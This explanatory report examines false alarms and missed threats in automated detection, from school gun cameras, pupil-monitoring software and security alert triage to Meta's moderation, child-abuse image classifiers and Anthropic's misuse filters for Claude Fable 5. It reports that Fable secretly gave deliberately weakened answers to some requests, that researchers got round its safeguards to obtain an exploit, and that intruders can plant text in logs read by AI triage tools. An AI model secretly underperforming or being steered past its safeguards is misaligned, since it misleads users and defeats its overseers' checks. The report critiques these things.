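|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert | Sent the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police | Reviewed it and cancelled it |
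| 7:17 p.m. | The principal | Reported it to the police officer assigned to the school |
| After 7:17 p.m. | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct, because school hours were over |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer to arrive | Responded to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Reviewers corrected the software's initial mistake within two minutes. The alert led to an armed police response when the principal reported it 11 minutes after the cancellation. Her report reached the police without going through the review. Principals receive both alerts and cancellations for information only, and this one had not seen the cancellation, according to Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance*.

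Nobody on that route stopped the mistake. The timeline has no record of the school's officer or the precinct asking the safety department whether the alert was still active, although someone from the county police had helped to cancel it. Omnilert had flagged an object that might be a gun, but by the time the message reached the officers, it was about a person with a weapon. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reported that the officers doubted the alert, but they had already detained Allen by then.

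The district responded with annual retraining. Administrators with concerns about an alert are to contact a senior safety or schools official, and the police are to remind school officers of the procedure after hours. The retraining addresses the right step but depends on people remembering it in an emergency. It would be safer to stop sending unreviewed alerts to people who aren't supposed to act on them, or to require the police dispatcher to check an alert's status. The check would take seconds, and officers could set off while the dispatcher made it.

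More false alerts are likely because the system uses over 7,000 cameras. Even if each camera produced one false alert every ten years, the district would receive about two a day. The district and the police showed a local councilman examples in which Omnilert had helped to prevent bad outcomes, but their joint statement does not include the number of those cases or of false alerts.

### Software that reads pupils' writing

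Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence or self-harm. The companies don't publish their false alert rates, so outsiders depend on schools that track them. Lurye (2025) analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press article *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms caused by homework.

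Some of these mistakes caused minor harm. The software deleted photography students' pictures from their accounts because it wrongly detected nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

About a third of the alerts concerned something officials thought worth attention, though not necessarily a dangerous pupil. That precision is good if an alert leads to a conversation with a counsellor. Officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If there were 50 such cases in the same ten months, about 4% of alerts were that serious.

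The number of alerts depends heavily on what a district counts. In one Washington state district, Gaggle alerts flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, or about 10%, and about 1 in 4 at one arts school, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. Lurye reports that the school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 alerts over four years from a district of more than 100,000 pupils, or roughly one a year for every 800 pupils. Differences in how troubled the pupils are seem unlikely to explain all of this roughly 80-fold gap. The Florida figure may include only alerts serious enough to reach the safety programme.

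A counsellor in the Washington district defended even false alarms as a chance to meet a pupil and build a relationship. That is reasonable if the alert leads only to a friendly talk, but in Polk County the alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health evaluation. Some may have saved a life, though we can't tell how many from the number alone. A lawyer for the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

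Other alerts led to arrests. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee joked in a school chat about killing Mexicans after her friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. In Florida, Snapchat's own software detected a girl's joke about school shootings, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

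A Tennessee law passed that year required immediate reporting of any threat of mass violence against a school. Such a law gives staff little discretion to consider whether a message is a joke, so a classifier's mistake about context can lead to police involvement. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school hadn't used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment".

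The evidence that monitoring prevents harm is much weaker than the evidence that it finds worrying messages. Gaggle has claimed that it saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF, a digital rights group, criticises this figure because it depends on the company's own measures. Knowing whether an alert saved a life would require estimating what the pupil would have done without it. A fairer test would introduce the software in some schools before others and compare rates of self-harm and violence, as Cornell and colleagues did with threat assessment guidelines.

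Students in Lawrence, Kansas, sued their school district in 2025, alleging that it searched everyone's writing "without any suspicion" of wrongdoing, the Lawrence Journal-World reported. The district later replaced Gaggle, its AI surveillance tool, with a rival product and asked the judge to dismiss the case. In April 2026, the judge ruled that the switch hadn't made the case moot, according to Signegy's *Kansas School Swapped AI Surveillance Tools to Escape a Lawsuit* (2026).

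### Too many alerts in network security

Axelsson's calculation implied that most alarms from a detector of computer break-ins would be false, and security teams still complain of this. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed analysts who handle such alerts. The 99% in the title is not a measured rate. The analysts said that many supposed false positives were correct detections of harmless behaviour, such as an administrator running a tool that attackers also use. A list of the administrators allowed to use that tool would help in a way that detecting it more accurately would not.

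Studies in other settings suggest how people respond to frequent alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors' and nurses' acceptance of reminders from medical software fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a visit. Some of that drop may have been good judgement, if the extra reminders were less useful. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) avoided this problem by controlling the share of malicious emails in a simulated office task. People were worse at spotting malicious emails when they made up 1% of messages than when they made up 20%. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare.

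People can also trust a machine too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. If security analysts behave similarly, a reviewer who sees the machine's result first is not an independent check on it.

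AI triage, in which a language model investigates alerts before a person does, can reduce alert fatigue, which leads people to ignore warnings. But it can also worsen deference, the tendency to accept whatever the machine suggests. A deferential analyst will close an alert if the model labels it harmless.

Several security companies now sell AI agents that investigate alerts and recommend whether to close them. In a 2025 Cloud Security Alliance study commissioned by one of these companies, Dropzone AI, 148 analysts investigated two simulated alerts. Those with AI help were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate. The result is encouraging, but two prepared cases can't show how analysts would behave after months of mostly correct AI advice.

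Analysts at work seem to have been more cautious. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding technical data or writing clearly, and rarely asked the model to decide whether something was malicious. There are still reasons for caution in 2026, because models flagged much harmless activity in security logs in the benchmark of attack investigations described earlier.

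Even imperfect triage could be a large improvement. Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which ten are real, and has time to read 200. If it picks them at random, it will see a real one about every five days. If an AI system closes all but 200 and keeps nine of the ten real alerts, the team will see nine a day. A good human ranking would narrow this gap, but many teams would accept missing the tenth real alert.

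They might never notice that loss. An analyst who checked 100 of the 9,800 closed alerts each day would find a wrongly closed one about every 98 days. The team can learn faster by staging attacks on its own network and counting how many of the resulting alerts the AI closes. The tests should include attacks that try to fool the model, because an intruder can often write text into the logs the model reads.

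### Comparing the four settings

| | Air passengers | Gun detection | Pupils' writing | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** | Wanted people are rare and unknown terrorists far rarer | Very low for guns on camera | Distress is fairly common, planned attacks very rare | Low per alert, though large networks face frequent attacks |
| **Cost of a false alarm** | Usually staff time, sometimes questioning or a search | Possibly an armed confrontation | Anything from a talk to an arrest | Usually minutes of work, sometimes a blocked account or server |
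| **Time to respond** | A day or two before the flight | Minutes | Minutes for an imminent threat, otherwise hours or days | Often minutes to hours |
| **Feedback** | Good on wanted people, poor on patterns | Quick on alerts, poor on missed guns | Mostly officials' own judgements | Good on staged attacks, incomplete on real ones |

Network security is best suited to acting on weak flags, because mistakes are usually easy to reverse and a team can attack its own network to measure what share of attacks it detects. Schools could run a similar but more limited test by walking replica guns past the cameras while the buildings are empty, to estimate how many guns the software misses. Passenger screening can test its database matching with invented bookings for wanted people. Invented bookings can also test software that looks for patterns of terrorist behavior, but only against behavior its designers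 already imagine.

Even gun detection can leave time for careful checking, though it allows the least time for review and has some of the worst consequences if review fails. Baltimore County's reviewers needed only two minutes to cancel the alert, and the police arrived 17 minutes later. Most messages from pupils leave much more time. Unless a message suggests that someone is in immediate danger, a school can talk to the pupil and read the rest of the conversation before it considers calling the police.

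## What has happened in content moderation?

A school district can look into each alert it receives, but a large social media company makes too many moderation decisions to look into each one. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million pieces of content from Facebook and 16.2 million from Instagram, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. That is over 570,000 mistakes a day, even though about nine in ten removals were correct.

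### Meta raises its thresholds

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. Its software would keep searching for illegal and high-severity content, but Meta would rely more on users' reports for milder violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) adds that the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before removing content.

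The campaign group EFF welcomed Meta's recognition that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence.

Meta has published figures on both kinds of error, so the change is a rough natural experiment. For missed content, Meta reports prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that go to posts that break the rules.

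| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1 to 2 in 10 removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | Half as many in the US | About 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Over 75% fewer in the US than before the change | Increased |
| Third quarter of 2025 | About 1 in 10 removals worldwide | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Similar, except while a bug more than doubled them | 0.15–0.16% |

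In the first half of 2025, mistakes fell and views of harmful content rose, as one would expect after a company raises its thresholds. Meta partly blamed the first-quarter rise in violent content on users sharing more of it, but its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the second-quarter rise to the changes made to reduce mistakes. Bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose in the first quarter, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. These first-quarter increases amount to at most three views in 10,000, which is smaller than the Center's warning might suggest.

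The later figures are harder to interpret. By the third quarter of 2025, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook was about three times its level in late 2024. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise largely to new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they label the samples. If reviewers now count more posts as violations, they will probably also judge more removals to be correct, so the mistake rate could fall even if decisions don't improve. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence, according to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If that AI makes the same errors as the systems that remove content, the figures will leave out the posts that both miss.

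A company can also make fewer mistakes by removing less. SMEX argues that Meta's numbers look better partly because it is searching for fewer violations, and Social Media Today points to a steep drop in Meta's action against bullying. Across all its rules, Meta removed about 1.6 billion pieces of content in the first quarter of 2025, down from nearly 2.4 billion the quarter before, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*. If the share of wrong removals had stayed the same, this drop alone would have cut mistakes by about a third.

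The third-quarter figures are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. Particle.news reports that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% since January, yet about 1 removal in 10 was still wrong. If that rate can be compared with the 1 to 2 in 10 from December 2024, Meta must have cut the removals it counts by at least 80%. Most of the improvement would then have come from removing less, and little from better judgement. Users still benefit when fewer legitimate posts are removed, but the improvement doesn't show that a removal is now much more likely to be right.

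The figures also don't show whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Meta counts mistaken removals in posts and missed violations in views, and a view of a beheading does more harm than a view of a mild insult. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct the same day, so some posts stopped counting as violations. Credible death threats are so rare that missing a few more would hardly change an average over all views.

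In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (April 2025), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised Meta for announcing the January changes "hastily", without saying what human rights checks it had done. The Board was concerned that the changes would affect some countries more than others, and asked Meta to assess whether relying less on automated detection would do more harm in places with armed conflicts or other crises. In cases decided the same day, it ruled that Meta had wrongly left up three posts that supported violence during Britain's 2024 riots, and had wrongly removed a drag artist's video over a term the artist used to describe themselves.

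### Known images and new ones

Meta kept searching automatically for child sexual abuse material, which companies detect in two main ways. The older method finds copies of known images. Once analysts confirm that an image shows abuse, they add its hash, a short digital fingerprint, to a shared list. Software then checks the hash of each upload against the list. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives companies' reports of such material, has shared over nine million hashes, according to *One Law, Two Problems* (Wilde, 2026).

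Hash matching wrongly flags an upload when an analyst has put a harmless image on the list, or when two different images have similar hashes. It misses copies that someone has altered enough to change the hash. A reviewer can check a match by comparing the upload with the image on the list, and correcting the list prevents the same error from happening again.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that a newly made image can't match any existing hash, and that generative AI has added to the supply of new images. To find these, a company needs a classifier that sorts images by what they show. The classifier may have to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, or a family's bath-time photo from abuse, and it can learn irrelevant patterns from its training data. Wilde reports that classifiers have even flagged pictures of flowers.

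Wilde, a critic of the EU's proposed rules on scanning for this material, argues that nobody can check a classifier's performance on new images, because that would require labelled examples of images nobody has yet identified. This is too strong as a claim about precision, since reviewers can look at the new images a classifier flags and count how many show abuse. The argument is much more convincing for recall, because offenders may start making images unlike those in any test. Wilde also notes that even for hash matching, outside researchers can't test against the real list, and nobody has published the method behind a well-known industry claim of one false positive in a trillion.

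### OpenAI's image classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier for detecting child sexual abuse in new images, free to vetted organisations. In a test on images users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

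Flags from the new classifier are therefore about twice as likely to be right, but how likely depends on how often the old tool was right. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive. The new one would find the same 100 among 520 flags, raising precision from 10% to 19%. If 500 of the original 1,000 had been abusive, precision would have risen from 50% to 96%. A company could reasonably treat a flag as strong evidence in the second case, but in the first, about four in five flags would still be wrong.

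Results from early partners give a better idea of how well the classifier performs, though each measured something different. At fal, a service for generating images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. The video-making company invideo AI said that one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This figure is recall, so it doesn't show how many harmless drawings the classifier flagged.

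OpenAI also published a model card, a document describing how a model was built and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) discuss its figures in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The main detection signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are typical, the classifier is between two and a half and four times as likely to miss abuse of a Black child as abuse of a child from another group. Other makers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs do better.

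ROOST, which makes free safety tools and helped distribute the classifier, adds that the card's results are weaker for images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video.

### From a flagged image to a suspect

Companies in the United States send their reports to NCMEC, which forwards them to the police in the user's country. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 of these reports in 2024 and judged 106,353 (52%) to be relevant under German criminal law. Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, according to police figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They confirmed 852 (20%) as child abuse material and found that at least 471 (11%) were not.

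These figures show that being reported to the police is much weaker evidence than the seriousness of the accusation suggests. They do not measure the precision of a classifier, because many reports come from hash matches or from users, and some concern text. An image can also break a company's rules or American law without being a crime in Germany, and a report can describe real abuse but contain too little information to investigate.

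Sometimes the software correctly flags an image, but the account's owner did not post it. In 2024, specialist prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people reported to them had done nothing wrong. The unit's head told Wilde that hijackers had used their social media accounts to post abuse material. A check for logins from a new device or country might have helped these people, but a better image classifier would not have. Each case still took up the time of the unit's 13 prosecutors, who each complete over a thousand investigations a year.

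A correct description of an image can also lead to a false accusation. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a father in San Francisco whose toddler had a swollen penis. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and a doctor used them to prescribe antibiotics. Google's software flagged a photo, and two days after the father took the pictures, Google disabled his account. He lost his emails, photos and phone number. Google also reported him. A police investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but couldn't reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google stood by its decision and did not restore the account.

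Human reviewers had examined that case, but they lacked the crucial fact of why he had taken the picture. He had explained this in his appeal. The harm came from treating an image that *could* show abuse as enough for a permanent ban, even after the police had investigated and found no evidence of it.

### The wave of bans at Meta

In the summer of 2025, users around the world complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often for supposed child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that tens of thousands had complained and more than 500 had contacted the BBC. Instagram suspended one of them, David (not his real name) from Aberdeen, on 4 June. He appealed the same day, but Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts, according to the BBC report that Muffett (2025) republished as *Instagram wrongly says some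 users breached child sex abuse rules*. RTC 89 FM, citing the same report, adds that he lost over ten years of messages and photos, received templated replies and never learned what he was supposed to have done. A children's intensive-care nurse in California received the same accusation on 2 July, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

TechRound reports that Meta admitted in June that it had wrongly removed some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem. Meta often declined to comment on individual cases, yet restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them. It said it uses AI and people to enforce its rules, and that it had removed 635,000 accounts in July over sexualised content involving children, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*.

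Complaints, like appeals, can't establish how often Meta was wrong, but even a low error rate would harm many people. If 1% of those 635,000 removals were mistakes, Meta wrongly accused 6,350 people in one month. The restored accounts are better evidence of a problem, because if Meta could reverse a decision within days of a journalist's call, it probably hadn't reviewed the case properly on appeal.

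Meta's figures on its January change leave out wrongful bans like these. Meta reported that its mistakes had fallen by three quarters, but its published mistake rates cover removed content, not disabled accounts. Even after the change, Meta kept its automated searches for severe violations, including child exploitation.

The Oversight Board took its first case about a permanently disabled account in 2026. In June, it upheld Meta's ban on a user who had made severe threats of violence against a journalist, but raised concerns about due process (*Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*). According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, the Board was troubled by the lack of human oversight, even in appeals by people with longstanding accounts. It wanted Meta to let users explain themselves in writing and to give them a dashboard showing their violations and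 AI's role in the decisions. Meta welcomed the ruling and said it would review the recommendations.

### Published error rates in the EU

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected threats to life. The Act also makes platforms publish reports on their moderation, which under Article 15 must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated tools. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish these reports twice a year and break the indicators down by official EU language. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect the data for these reports to fit a common template.

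The Act doesn't define an error rate, however. Suppose a platform's software screens 100 million posts and removes 1 million, of which 100,000 broke no rule. If 5% of the wronged users appeal and 80% of those succeed, the platform reverses 4,000 removals. It could then describe the same software in any of these ways:

| What the platform counts | Calculation | "Error rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals found by auditing a sample | 100,000 / 1,000,000 | 10% |
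| Removals reversed on appeal | 4,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.4% |
| Wrong removals among all posts screened | 100,000 / 100,000,000 | 0.1% |

A platform can score better on the second method by making appeals difficult. The third depends mostly on how many harmless posts people write. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that about 1 in 10 removals was wrong (the first method) and that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all posts were wrongly removed (the third). Both figures are accurate, but only the first helps a user whose post was removed judge whether Meta was right.

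Companies' figures are also hard to compare with one another. Meta's precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, counting every kind of removal, from nudity to drug sales. The 72% at fal covers only high-confidence flags for one very serious kind of content, and the 25% at invideo AI counts bans, so an abusive image that led to some other response would look like an error. Meta's software isn't necessarily the most accurate, because some kinds of content, such as spam, are much easier to recognise than a child's age.

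Report counts are even less informative about accuracy. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, while Meta sent over 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2025. Meta has far more users sharing pictures, and a company that searches harder will report more. For a fair comparison, independent reviewers would have to judge random samples of each company's automated decisions by the same rules, separately for each type of content. ROOST has begun this kind of research on tools that detect child abuse material.

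### How many errors are acceptable?

Child-safety groups and privacy advocates weigh these errors very differently. The strongest argument for searching widely is that a new image may be the only sign that someone is abusing a child now. A wrongly flagged adult can explain and get an account back, but a missed child may suffer for years. Each new viewing of an image also harms the child in it. Rodriguez and colleagues write that it is "not okay for any child to be missed" because a system performs poorly. They want developers to publish their systems' failures, rather than flag everything, so that others can set sensible thresholds and plan for human review.

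Privacy advocates' best argument is that most of the people searched have given no reason for suspicion. Suppose a messaging service carries a billion private images a day and one in a million shows abuse. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would find 800 of the 1,000 abusive images and also flag about a million harmless ones. Strangers would have to look through a million private pictures a day, many of them intimate, and any they misjudged could send the police to an innocent family's home. The assumed false-positive rate is also favorable to the classifier. Research classifiers that the North Rhine-Westphalia prosecutors tested on seized material had rates of 5% to 7%, according to Wilde, although their designers had accepted more false alarms in order to miss less abuse material.

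Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different systems. The child-safety argument is persuasive for hash matching and for a classifier that flags uploads to an image generator for trained reviewers. Abusive images are probably more common among those uploads than in family chats, and the first consequence of a false alarm is that an employee looks at a picture. The argument is much less persuasive for classifiers that search everyone's private messages, because nearly all the flags could be wrong and reviewing a private message is itself an intrusion.

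Wilde proposes that the EU treat the two kinds of detection separately. Authorities could order a service to look for known images if it published its error rates on real traffic. They could order a search for new images only after someone had registered a plan for measuring how well the search works, including how reviewers would determine what each image actually shows. Child-safety groups could object that children will suffer while officials argue over study designs. A small trial with a fixed end date would answer part of that objection, since it would start finding abused children while producing the precision figures that the law's drafters lack.

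## How do AI companies set their misuse filters?

An AI company can check a chatbot's reply before the user has read all of it and withhold that one answer, which is milder than closing the user's account. But the check has to cover every exchange and finish almost at once. Checking every exchange thoroughly is expensive, while a crude check blocks too many harmless people.

### Anthropic's two-stage filter

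Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused 0.38% of live traffic and increased the computing power needed by almost a quarter.

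*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that uses less compute. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude computes while writing, scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, which scores the request and reply together. The system combines the two scores and blocks the reply if the result is too high.

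The probe's false alarms are acceptable because a flag only sends the exchange to the classifier. In tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, which would be a serious fault if it made the final decision. The errors of the probe and the classifier also differed more than those of two classifiers, so the second stage adds information. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which a fast model checks whether a conversation concerns biology before a model that uses more compute evaluates it.

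Anthropic ran the new system in a "shadow" test on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of all traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so over 99% of the escalated exchanges would have gone through. The older system's refusal rate was 0.38%.

The two-stage design doesn't explain that whole difference. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. A two-stage system without the probe refused 0.036%, or about 140 fewer exchanges per million than Anthropic's preferred system. But the preferred system needed only about an eighth as much extra computing and, in tests, allowed fewer successful attacks.

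The evidence on missed threats comes from people Anthropic invited to break its filters. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 on the older one. This is encouraging, but if both systems were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for several of the systems so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. This limits how many users the filter annoys, and recall is whatever the classifier can achieve within that limit. The method is practical when nobody knows the base rate, but it doesn't show that a refused exchange was likely to be dangerous.

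### Estimating false positives from refusals

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a 0.05% refusal rate "on harmless queries". But that rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, and the paper doesn't report how many of the refused queries were harmless.

The table shows three situations that would all produce 500 refusals per million exchanges, assuming the filter catches 90% of harmful ones.

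| Harmful exchanges per million | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 1.8% | 0.049% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 18% | 0.041% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.005% |

Given the refusal rate, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05% even if every refused exchange were harmless, so Anthropic's wording doesn't make the filter look better than it is. But precision, the share of refused exchanges that were actually harmful, could be almost anything. Anthropic could estimate this by having reviewers judge a random sample of refused exchanges, though the reviewers would first have to agree on whether, say, an advanced virology question counts as harmful.

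An average over all traffic also doesn't show who receives the refusals. If they all fell on the 1% of exchanges that concern biology or chemistry, the filter would refuse 5% of those. A working chemist might then be refused every day, even though most people would never notice the filter.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because of its ability in fields such as hacking. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

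Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the filters cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In biology and chemistry, Fable passed most requests to Opus. Overall, the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions. The 0.05% rate in the Sonnet 4.5 test was per exchange, and a session can contain many exchanges, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. If a typical session had ten exchanges and flags were spread randomly among them, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.5% of exchanges, or ten times the rate in the Sonnet 4.5 test.

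Users soon found that the biology filter flagged harmless requests. Silicon Canals reports that journalists testing the filter triggered it by asking "What are mitochondria" and by asking about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said it was flagging practically the first message of new coding sessions.

Under another restriction, Fable would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI research without telling the user, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It backed down after critics objected that people should know when a tool is giving them weakened answers.

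Within days of the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed no ability unique to its strongest models. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This stricter filter, added in response to one known failure, applied to all users. Anthropic admitted that it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Poireault gives no figure for the increase.

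On 7 August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users could now get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms, biology lessons and more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which was by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

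If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, at least 85% of the earlier biology flags were false positives under the new rules. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), but it doesn't report in the announcement what share of that research the classifier catches. Anthropic also says some false positives will remain because the filter deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless.

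Anthropic's main defence of the launch filter is that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Its tests suggested that Fable could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Because rerouting does little harm, this risk could justify a very low threshold.

But the benefit of blocking an answer also depends on what the answer contains. An explanation of mitochondria gives a weapons developer nothing that isn't in a school textbook, so blocking it prevents no harm even if the person asking is dangerous. Anthropic filters its models differently for the same reason. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 answers biology questions without passing them to another model because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

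Timing is a better defence of the broad filter. Anthropic says waiting for a precise one would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. Biologists could still use the older model, and everyone else got the new one sooner. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary filter, but it gets weaker the longer the filter stays.

### What each response costs a harmless user

A flag from the same classifier can have very different consequences for the user.

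| Response | What a harmless user loses |
|---|---|
| Rerouting with a notice | Some quality in the answer |
| Hidden weakening | Quality, and the chance to notice and look elsewhere |
| Refusal | The answer, unless they rephrase or use another service |
| Vetted access | Time and privacy, or access altogether if they don't qualify |
| Account ban | Every use of the service, including unrelated work |

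Rerouting is usually the mildest response to a flag, but it can be more disruptive than it seems during a long task. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped midway. The user may not have written the words that caused the flag. On Opus 5, the cybersecurity check also covers files, search results and connected tools, so a document the model reads can trigger it.

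The response to a flagged request can also depend on how someone reaches the model. Anthropic's own apps sent flagged Fable requests to the older Opus 4.8. The developer interface refused them unless the developer had set up a fallback, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. A company that built a medical product on Fable could therefore have received refusals where a user of Anthropic's apps would have received answers from Opus 4.8.

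Hidden weakening affects fewer people but is much harder to justify. Users who don't know that a weaker model has answered may rely on a bad answer when they could have checked it or asked elsewhere, and they can't appeal against a decision they never learn about. Secrecy makes it harder for malicious users to learn where the filter's limits are, but it also gives everyone else reason to doubt every poor answer.

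**Vetted access** lets a company use information that isn't in the conversation. Anthropic currently has two schemes, described on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Security teams can apply through the Cyber Verification Program to use advanced hacking abilities on models including Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Biologists can apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology filters. In August, Anthropic also said it had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models.

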